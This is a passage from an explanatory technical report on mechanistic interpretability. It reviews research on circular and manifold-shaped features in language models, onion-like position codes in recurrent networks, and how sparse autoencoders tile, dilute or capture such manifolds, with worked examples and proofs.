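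The team traced these circles to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons, which fall into groups by period. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Moving the activation around the number circles also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the circles came from probes trained only on addition. But the team had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get this effect, which suggests that later layers also use something else.

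So saying that the model computes with the weekday circle overstates the circle's role. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle stores the day in the question, and a similar circle appears later for the answer, but the model uses other features for the addition in between. Those features are also multidimensional, so the case against one-dimensional features doesn't depend on whether the model uses the circle to add. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may be specific to this model, and they tested only questions that count forwards.

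### The space between the days

The weekday circle may be a continuous ring or only seven separate points. Evidence from Mistral 7B suggested a ring. When Engels and colleagues plotted the model's activations for phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", the early ones lay slightly towards Monday and the late ones slightly towards Wednesday. Olah proposed this pattern as a sign of one continuous feature.

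The second finding comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the activation along it in small steps. The model's most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they moved in a straight line from one day to another, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words. Distances along the curve also matched differences in the model's output more closely than straight-line distances. For days of the week, the correlation was 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line, and for months it was 0.89 and 0.53.

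Neither finding shows that the model uses the points between days, because any smooth curve through seven points has points between them, whether or not the network ever produces those activations. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for meaning in the arcs between days, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

They first repeated the steering at layer 2, which many more layers follow. The output now changed in steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly halfway between two days. They also measured how much a small push along the ring at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. The effect was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The change at layer 28 may therefore have been smooth because that layer is close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation becomes a gradual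 change in the probabilities of the seven words.

Next they tried the time of day, with sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday." Late hours shifted the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The team then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along the direction that separates late times from early ones changed it by between one and two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle.

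A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the day is uncertain. To test this, the team wrote 6,720 sentences that favour one day over another to varying degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They read the activation at the full stop. If uncertainty lay along the ring, an even split between two days should put the activation on the arc between them. Instead, the activation moved towards the centre while staying close to one day's spoke, the line from the centre of the circle through that day's point. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43, while the angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. As the sentences came to favour the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outwards again. Five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave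 the same pattern, though the spokes of adjacent days are too close together to separate cleanly.

Finally, they took 49,678 web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. The activations for each day were scattered and seemed to fill the arcs between days. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, rather than moving individual days towards their neighbours on the ring.

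This removes most of the support for a continuous weekday feature. The remaining structure is close to seven ordinary directions in calendar order, with distance along each one reflecting confidence, which is how the linear representation hypothesis describes strength. Such a feature is reducible by the strict definition above, and a dictionary with one atom per day would lose little of it.

As Mendel pointed out, a list of seven separate features doesn't explain the order of the days of the week. The order may come from the training text. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, two other groups showed in 2026 that the statistics of the text reflect how similar the days are to one another and shape the geometry of the activations. A circle could then form even if the model doesn't use it.

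Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circle as spurious, and they accept that the link between low sensitivity and naturally occurring activations needs more study. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the output words for the days, though a weaker version remained when they excluded those words. Weekdays are also a poor test of continuity, since there are only seven of them. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

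### Position stored as magnitude

Circles and spokes still fit the rest of the linear picture, since their contributions add and their length represents strength. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a more serious counterexample. It studies gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and store everything they have read in a single vector, the hidden state. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. All of them learned the task, with accuracies between 95% and 100%.

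The hidden state must record the token at each position. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each position would have its own subspace. The team searched for such subspaces by swapping their contents between sequences and checking whether the network then repeated the expected tokens. They also searched for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both searches worked on the large networks and failed on the smallest. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the right sequence.

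| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One magnitude per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The bottom row shows results for a different idea, which the team got from looking at the networks' gates. A gate controls how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the last. The direction identifies the token, and the magnitude identifies its position. The team calls this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the layers one by one.

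Suppose token A has direction (1, 0), token B has direction (0, 1), and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, B becomes

1·(0, 1) + 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.01·(0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The second coordinate is larger, so the network outputs B. It receives this output as its next input and can subtract B at scale 1, which leaves (0.1, 0.01). The first coordinate is now larger, so the network outputs A. Subtracting A at scale 0.1 leaves (0, 0.01), so the last token is B.

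No projection can isolate the third token. Changing it from B to A adds 0.01·(1, −1) to the vector, while the same change to the first token adds 1·(1, −1). Any projection that responds to the third token therefore responds a hundred times as strongly to the first. In the networks with 64 dimensions, even a nonlinear probe could not decode the sequence in a single step. Only probes that removed the tokens one at a time succeeded.

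The vector is still a sum of fixed directions with positive coefficients, so a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct it perfectly. With A and B as its atoms, the latents would be 0.1 and 1.01, which would usually be interpreted as A being weakly present and B strongly present. That interpretation would miss the order of the tokens, which the network needs and which is encoded in the digits of the latents.

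The small networks probably use this code because they lack space. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions takes 270 directions, which is a lot to distinguish in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30. The large networks have room for separate subspaces and use them. The magnitude intervention also works on the large networks, but they may not rely on magnitudes. Their gates also close in sequence, and the paper suggests that the intervention can imitate that pattern closely enough to succeed.

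Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could learn onion representations, but they did not test this. One reason for doubt is that the code suits sequences recalled in order or in reverse and can't give direct access to an item in the middle. Another is that a GRU has to fit the whole sequence into one vector, whereas a transformer keeps a separate activation for every token and can look back at them. But a large language model has to represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, which the researchers think could lead to similar codes.

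## How a dictionary of directions represents a curve

The four-atom dictionary described earlier reconstructs a unit circle exactly, but it needs two active latents at almost every point. A larger dictionary with atoms spaced all around the circle can activate only the nearest atom at each point, with a small reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty largely determines which code training favours.

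### The cost of an exact circle

Suppose n atoms are evenly spaced around the circle and only the nearest is active. If a point lies at an angle φ from that atom, the best reconstruction is the point's projection onto the atom, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The angle is never more than π/n in either direction, and averaging sin²φ over that range gives

mean squared error = ½[1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n)]

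The mean squared error is 0.18 for 4 atoms, 0.05 for 8 and 0.013 for 16. Every point has length 1 and the circle is centred on the origin, so these numbers are also the fraction of variance unexplained. For large n the error is about 3.3/n², so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to a quarter.

If the loss also includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, the exact code has a loss of 2λ at almost every point, while the code with one active latent has a loss of λ plus its error. The second loss is lower when the error is below λ, which requires a λ above 0.18 with 4 atoms but only above 0.013 with 16. For any positive λ, a large enough dictionary gives the code with one active latent the lower loss.

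An L1 penalty also favours more atoms, because adding atoms reduces the sum of the active latents' values, even though the two nearest atoms still rebuild each point exactly. With four atoms, the values of the two active latents add up to 1.27 on average. With eight, they add up to 1.05, and with sixteen, to 1.01.

The same reasoning applies to other shapes. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) points out that an exact code for a feature that occupies b dimensions uses b active latents, while an atom that fits one neighbourhood of the feature uses only one. As the limit on active latents tightens, the best code covers the feature with many local atoms. The penalty alone can therefore produce a large set of narrow latents, so finding such a set doesn't show that the network distinguishes those narrow ranges.

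### When common curves take latents from rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added latents, the autoencoders divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the total loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. This could be a problem in a real dictionary because a latent that refines a common curve is not available for a rarer feature.

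To study the trade-off, they treated training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. They assumed that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, although they accept that real autoencoders violate both assumptions. The expected loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where p_i is how often feature i is present, n_i is the number of latents it receives, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on that feature. The n_i must add up to N, the size of the dictionary.

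If every feature is either present or absent, one latent represents it perfectly and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of N latents then gives one to each of the N most common features, so the number of features it finds grows in proportion to its size. With a curve, each extra latent still reduces the loss a little. Following Ari Brill's model of neural network scaling, the team let the loss on each feature fall as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents given to that feature, and let the frequency of the i-th most common feature fall as i^(−(1+α)). A small β means that extra latents keep reducing the loss on a curve for a long time. A large α means that the less common features are very rare.

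In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever feature it went to. This gives feature i a number of latents proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, making the dictionary ten times as large only increases the number of features found about fivefold.

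A single curve can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve with β far below α, and every other feature was either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97% of its latents went to the curve.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way, because they know neither exponent. To estimate α, they measured how often latents are active in a few autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for its Gemma 2 models. When the latents are ranked by frequency, the frequencies fall with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model this exponent equals 1 + α, so the measurements would make α negative and put the autoencoders in the harmless case. They also estimated α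 from the rate at which language models improve with size and got 0.07 and 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

The evidence on β depends on the manifold's shape. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and for the higher-dimensional spheres the loss could keep falling until the autoencoder had at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied between 0.5 and 2 in their distance from the origin, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoders had apparently learned one latent for each direction along each axis, like the four-atom code for the circle. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do no such harm in practice, since real features probably vary in intensity. The weekday features that Engels and colleagues found vary in this way.

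The encoder's threshold may explain why varying intensity prevents fine division. To respond to a point in its own direction at a distance of 0.5 from the origin, a latent needs a threshold below 0.5. At a distance of 2, the same latent is active on points up to about 75 degrees away, so it can't be confined to a narrow arc. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU, which both apply a threshold in this way. The result may not hold for TopK, which compares latents with one another and so can select the atom nearest in angle at every distance.

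Michaud and colleagues also looked directly for curves finely divided among many latents, since neighbouring atoms on such a curve would be almost parallel. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, they found few latents whose nearest neighbour had a very high cosine similarity. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined, the nearest neighbour of each was dead, with no activations in more than 250 million tokens. These dictionaries therefore don't seem to contain curves with thousands of latents each. The test could easily miss curves divided among fewer latents, because 24 atoms evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine of only 0.966 with their neighbours.

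### Capture, tiling and dilution

The number of latents on a curve isn't enough to determine how they represent it together. Bhalla and colleagues, who also worked mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined which latents are active as a point moves along a manifold. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds. They treat this as a working model rather than a claim about all networks. They describe each manifold by how many numbers it takes to specify a position on it and by k, the dimension of the space it occupies. A position on a circle or a helix takes one number, but k is 2 for the circle and 3 for the helix. The number of atoms needed to span the shape depends on k.

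An autoencoder captures a manifold if a fixed group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. The autoencoder uses the same latents everywhere on the manifold, and their values change smoothly with position. In tiling, each atom covers a stretch of the manifold and becomes inactive where the next one becomes active. In dilution, several overlapping atoms are active at each point, the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold, and the total number of atoms used across it is much larger than k. The paper uses "shattering" for what this report calls tiling, and "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

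Capture, tiling and dilution can all reconstruct a manifold accurately. Capture gives a reader a few coordinates that locate any point on it, and tiling gives a series of landmarks. Dilution gives neither, so Bhalla and colleagues consider it the real problem for interpretability.

They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace (apart from a constant offset), and k atoms of the dictionary span that subspace. Suppose also that no two atoms in the whole dictionary have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value, and that

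μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with a small error, an idealised encoder using the same dictionary captures it with an error of the same order. For a circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so every pair of atoms must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For a helix, μ must be below 1/5, so the angle must be more than 78.5 degrees. When atoms are this far apart, each point in the subspace has only one representation that uses k atoms or fewer. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that picks atoms one at a time and refits their coefficients after each choice, then always finds that representation.

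The theorem assumes that the right atoms are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't predict that training will produce capture. A dictionary that tiles even one circle finely breaks the condition, because neighbouring atoms are too similar. The idealised encoder is also more accurate than a real one, which computes every latent in a single step. This difference in accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

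Matching pursuit can use negative coefficients, but a standard autoencoder's latents can't be negative. With two latents, the decoder can reach only the wedge between their atoms, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three atoms. The exact four-atom code contains opposite pairs with a cosine of −1, which violates the theorem's condition, and it uses twice as many atoms as the definition of capture allows. A standard autoencoder could therefore represent a circle perfectly without capturing it in the strict sense.

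### A test with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data. They made 48 manifolds, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, and placed them at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four of them, with a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, between 3 and 25 of them active at a time, on two million such sums.

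The researchers knew what each manifold contributed to each sum, so they could directly measure how well the autoencoder captured each manifold. For each one, they chose the few atoms that best explained its contribution, kept the encoder's values for them, and set all other latents to zero. The score is the fraction of the contribution's variance that these few atoms reconstruct.

The score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, the autoencoders shared atoms among unrelated manifolds, and with many more, they spread each manifold across redundant atoms. The peak came at fewer latents than one might expect, because four of these manifolds chosen at random together span about ten dimensions. The team later grouped latents by when they were active, and the groups matched the true manifolds best with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to ten.

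Even the best such autoencoder may capture the manifolds poorly. Fel and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the earlier study, ran a similar test with 128 features, half of them straight lines. They chose the best TopK autoencoder from a range of settings and allowed it as many atoms per feature as the feature has dimensions. These atoms explained only about 53% of the variance, while a method given the true subspaces explained 99%.

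### Years, days and colours in Llama

For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19. They compared five types of autoencoder: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each activation. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation alone. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, with roughly 64 to 256 active. They analysed the dictionaries that explained more than about 85% of the variance.

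To find manifolds, the researchers wrote sets of sentences that each varied one concept, and recorded the activation at the last token. For temperature, they used "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different numbers for {f}. Other sets covered colours, ages, dates, places, days of the week, formality, sentence length and political leaning. Along their main directions of variation, the activations formed smooth shapes in which similar values lay close together. The colours, for example, formed a bowl with hue changing around it.

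They then tested whether these shapes affect the output. For temperature, they averaged the activations within 5 to 10 ranges and moved the activation from one average to the next in small steps. The model's probabilities shifted gradually through words from "freezing" to "burning". This shows that moving the activation in this direction affects the output, but it's weaker evidence that the model uses every point in between. In tests with weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that steering late in a network can produce smooth changes even where the same steering early on produces abrupt ones.

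Bhalla and colleagues then ran the capture test on Llama and averaged the results over manifolds and types of autoencoder. The variance explained rose as they allowed more atoms for each manifold, and levelled off only when the group was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. Some of the excess could come from the fact that latents can't be negative, which can double the number of atoms a shape needs, but that wouldn't explain groups several times too large.

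Plots of each latent's value against position on the manifold showed that many latents were active over a limited range, which overlapped with the ranges of others. Neuroscientists call this kind of plot a tuning curve when it describes a neuron. On the weekday manifold, different latents covered different days. The boundaries between their ranges depended on the type of autoencoder, with TopK dividing the space by angle and ReLU with L1 dividing it along straight lines.

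Most autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit of a year, and so were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years manifold as a helix and count this split as fragmentation of it. But a helix that turns once per decade has these same two coordinates, since the angle gives the last digit and the distance along the axis gives the decade. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model represents numbers on a circle with a period of ten and uses that circle for addition. The latents may therefore separate two variables that the network also represents separately.

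### Unstable dictionaries, brittle steering and poor labels

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain three well-known complaints about sparse autoencoders. The first is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different latents, which would happen if many sets of atoms covered the same curve equally well. When they compared autoencoders of different types, the atoms matched poorly, but the latents' values on points from a single manifold matched well. Some of this agreement is expected, since all the autoencoders reconstruct the same points accurately. If, as Peng and colleagues found in embedding models, about 70% of the atoms in a mid-sized dictionary have a match in every larger one, manifolds would explain at most why the remaining atoms don't.

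The second complaint is that adding one atom to an activation often fails to steer the model as intended. The weekday circle shows how this could happen. Suppose Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday each have an atom pointing to their place on a unit circle. Adding the Wednesday atom to a Monday activation gives a point at Tuesday's angle, 1.25 times the usual distance from the centre. Reaching Wednesday also requires subtracting the Monday atom. Bhalla and colleagues steered with averages of activations rather than single atoms, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation. The explanation also applies only to concepts that lie on curves, and steering can fail for other reasons.

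The third complaint is that automatic labels, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate a latent, are often vague or wrong. Dilution could cause this, because a latent that is active on parts of several shapes has no simple description. Tiling need not cause this problem, since "Tuesday" is a good label for an atom that covers Tuesday. The team didn't test whether labels are worse for latents on manifolds than for others.

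Other known defects produce similar symptoms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses splitting, in which one concept is spread over several latents, and absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a broader one's role. A latent for "starts with a" might be inactive on "apple" if a latent for "apple" already includes that information. According to the survey, a search for a latent can fail for several reasons, including the training data and the encoder. The manifold account is another plausible explanation for these failures, but so far it is supported mostly by argument.

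### Grouping latents by when they are active

If several latents represent one manifold, a researcher has to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping atoms that point in similar directions, but this method can easily fail. In the four-atom code for the circle, every pair of atoms is either perpendicular or opposite, so a search for similar atoms would never group them. Tiling causes the same difficulty, because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

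Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists have used for the joint activity of neurons. For each latent, s_i is +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, given the state of all the other latents. It is zero if they are independent once the others are known.

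This last condition is the Ising model's advantage over an ordinary correlation. A latent for temperature and a latent for city names might be correlated because both topics are common in weather reports. If another latent represents weather reports, the model can attribute the correlation to that latent and set the direct coupling between the first two near zero.

Negative couplings matter because tiles exclude one another. If an activation lies on Monday's stretch of the circle, the latents for other days are inactive. A method that links only latents that are active together would separate the days, while the Ising method uses strong exclusion as evidence for grouping them. Within a group, capture should give mostly positive couplings, tiling mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. To form the groups, the team ignores the couplings' signs and uses a standard algorithm to find sets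 of strongly coupled latents. It then checks that the latents' values in each set vary in only a few dimensions.

Exclusion is hard to detect between rare latents. If two latents are each active on one token in a thousand and are independent, they will be active together on about one token in a million. It therefore takes many millions of tokens to tell whether the two latents exclude each other or have just not coincided yet.

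The team compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between atoms and correlation between latents' values both failed to separate them. The test was small, with only nine hand-picked latents, and gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure. When applied to a whole dictionary of 32,768 latents, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political leaning, though the team had not specified these groups in advance. It also found a new group, which seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

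*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups latents by mutual information and obtains 814 groups of at least four latents. This measure connects latents that tend to be active together, but also latents that tend not to be. It includes indirect associations too, so some of the groups may reflect topics that occur together.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to parts of several manifolds blur the boundaries between groups. The method should work best when a manifold's latents either all act together or all exclude one another, but the team found real autoencoders in a state of dilution, which has neither pattern. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they also tried correlations and Ising-style couplings, on autoencoders for vision models, "without great success".

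They also measured the problem on artificial data with 128 known features. On average, single atoms explained 36% of the variance in a feature's contribution. Grouping the atoms by partial correlation, which removes indirect associations, raised this to 65%. When some features tended to occur together, the figure fell to 59%, while the figure for another grouping method fell from 60% to 41%. Removing indirect associations therefore helps, but grouping still works less well when features occur together, as they often do in language.

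### Dictionaries made of groups

One alternative to grouping latents afterwards is to build groups into the dictionary (quadratic latents are another remedy). Fel and colleagues replace single atoms with blocks of a few atoms each. The encoder selects whole blocks by the length of their combined contribution, and within an active block the coefficients can take any value, including negative ones. A circle then needs one block of two atoms, and an exact code is no longer less sparse than a local one. Specifying which blocks are active also takes fewer bits, about 89 for 8 of 8,192 three-atom blocks, compared with about 271 for 24 of 24,576 single atoms.

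In the test with 128 artificial features, single blocks explained between 93% and 97% of the variance, compared with 53% for the TopK autoencoder. The team also studied a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each detect curved edges in a certain range of orientations. Earlier work with a sparse autoencoder had found more latents, each responding to a narrower range. A single block was active at every orientation and contained the whole circle, which suggests that the narrow latents each covered part of one manifold.

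A block can capture a whole manifold, but training doesn't always produce this result. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial test, one of the three designs recovered an average of 77% of manifolds well. Some manifolds split across two blocks, each of which represented roughly the dimensions that the other missed. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and the manifolds that split varied between training runs. Every manifold fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs, so the splitting seems to come from training and not from the manifolds' shapes. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of manifolds recovered well to 90%.

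Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used labelled objects in photographs to encourage each block to represent one kind of object. For categories whose labels they had withheld, the best single block detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59% for blocks trained with the same labels but without Chang and Krutsylo's initialisation and adaptive weighting. All these results on real networks come from vision models. Fel and colleagues found that a typical block in those models uses about three dimensions, but language models may need a different number.

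## What the encoder's threshold can and cannot detect

A sparse autoencoder can misrepresent an activation even when its dictionary contains the right atoms, because the encoder must also select which atoms to use. A standard encoder does this in one step, computing a weighted sum for each latent and then keeping either the sums above a threshold or the largest ones. For some arrangements of features, this rule fails to select the right atoms, even if every feature is a direction and the features' contributions add.

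### The region in which a latent is active

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the encoder geometrically. Its linear part turns the activation into a vector v with one number per latent. The nonlinear part then replaces v with the nearest point in some set S:

σ(v) = the z in S that minimises ‖z − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. The nearest one to (3, −1, 2) is (3, 0, 2), which ReLU returns. For TopK, the vectors in S must also have at most k positive entries, so with k = 1 the nearest is (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function projects onto vectors of zeros and ones. Training therefore optimizes the dictionary under a restriction that the encoder places on the latents.

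This restriction determines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Under TopK, which keeps only the k largest latent activations, the region is made up of pyramids that share a tip, so whether the latent is active depends on the input's direction from that point and not on its distance.

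A latent can respond to one concept alone only if its region contains that concept and excludes the others. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and each need the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality because we can infer from an encoder which arrangements of concepts it will handle, or design an encoder for a known arrangement.

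### Clusters that no half-plane isolates

To test flat boundaries, the team made six round clusters of points in a plane, each representing one concept. The centres are 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin, and their distances from it alternate between 1 and 3. The three outer centres form a triangle whose sides are at least 1.5 from the origin, so the three inner centres lie inside it. A half-plane that contains none of the outer centres contains no part of the triangle, and therefore no inner centre. This means no half-plane can isolate an inner cluster, although one can easily isolate an outer cluster.

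The team scored latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's active points that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points on which the latent is active). A latent whose half-plane contains one inner and one outer cluster has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. With three clusters, the F1 is 1/2. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents scored about equally on both, but not well on either, even though angle alone distinguishes all six clusters.

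All the autoencoders reached similar reconstruction errors, so FVU would not have revealed the difference. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the work, argues that the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare autoencoders.

The same problem would arise in the earlier example of a network that stores "cat" as a short vector and "dog" as a long one along the same direction. A half-space that contains the short vector but not the long one must also contain the origin. A latent that was active for "cat" but not for "dog" would therefore also be active when no animal was present.

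### Concepts of unequal dimension

TopK has a different weakness, which is that it activates the same number of latents on every input. The team tested it on five clusters in 128 dimensions, which had the same total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied. A k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster would therefore use over 126 latents on every point of the 6-dimensional one, which needs only about six. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters. BatchTopK, which the team did not test, might also adapt, because it fixes only the average number of active latents.

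Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE, for both cases. For each latent, it computes the squared distance d between the activation and a learned point called a prototype. It then projects the numbers −λd onto the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The projection shifts all the numbers by the same amount and replaces negative results with zero.

Suppose λ is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.5 and 2. Adding 0.8 to −0.1, −0.5 and −2 gives 0.7, −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 and −1.2, so the latents are (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the second squared distance were 1.5, the result would be (1, 0, 0). The number of active latents can therefore vary, and a latent's region can be a bounded patch around its prototype. (Quadratic encoders, which multiply coordinates together, can also produce curved boundaries.)

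SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1 on both inner and outer clusters. In the 128-dimensional test, the number of active latents nearly matched each cluster's dimension at the best setting. The team also trained autoencoders on a two-layer transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, and some SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly. On the vision model DINOv2, tested with photographs from ten classes, SpaDE's best latents scored highest on every class and perfectly on four.

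Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that these tests used mutually exclusive concepts. Each word in the grammar has one part of speech, and each photograph has one class label. Under superposition, an activation combines many features, so the activations that contain a given feature may lie far apart. A half-space can include all of them, but a patch around one prototype probably can't. SpaDE also sometimes split one cluster among several latents. The team presents SpaDE to illustrate how an autoencoder can be designed from known geometry, and doesn't claim it is the best one for every case.

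### The amortisation gap

A one-step encoder can also fail on an ordinary sparse sum. Take the three features from earlier whose directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose the first is present at strength 3 and the second at strength 1. The dot products of the activation 3v₁ + v₂ with the three directions are

3 − 0.5 = 2.5,  1 − 1.5 = −0.5,  −1.5 − 0.5 = −2

After ReLU, the latents are (2.5, 0, 0). The encoder underestimates the first feature and misses the second, although the activation determines both. Since the three directions sum to zero, the non-negative codes that reconstruct this activation all have the form (3 + c, 1 + c, c). Only c = 0 leaves one feature inactive, so a search for the sparsest code would find (3, 1, 0).

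The difference between this code and the encoder's is an amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard encoder always has such a gap when a network stores more features (N) than it has dimensions (M). They assume that at most K features are active at a time, where K is at least 2, that the directions are suitably spread out, and that M is at least about K log(N/K). This last condition is the earlier bound for unrestricted decoding, which comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

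The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a one-step encoder recovers every allowed code. Let a_ij be the amount that one unit of feature j adds to latent i before the threshold. If only feature i is present, at strength s_i, latent i must equal s_i, so a_ii = 1. If feature j is also present, at strength s_j, latent i receives s_i + a_ij s_j but must still equal s_i, so a_ij = 0. The same holds for every pair, so each feature affects only its own latent, and the N features have N independent effects. But the encoder receives only M numbers, and a linear map of M numbers can have at most M independent effects. Since M is smaller than N, no such encoder exists.

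O'Neill and colleagues wrote the proof for ReLU, but the step about pairs also applies to TopK and JumpReLU because it uses only the values of active latents, which both functions leave unchanged.

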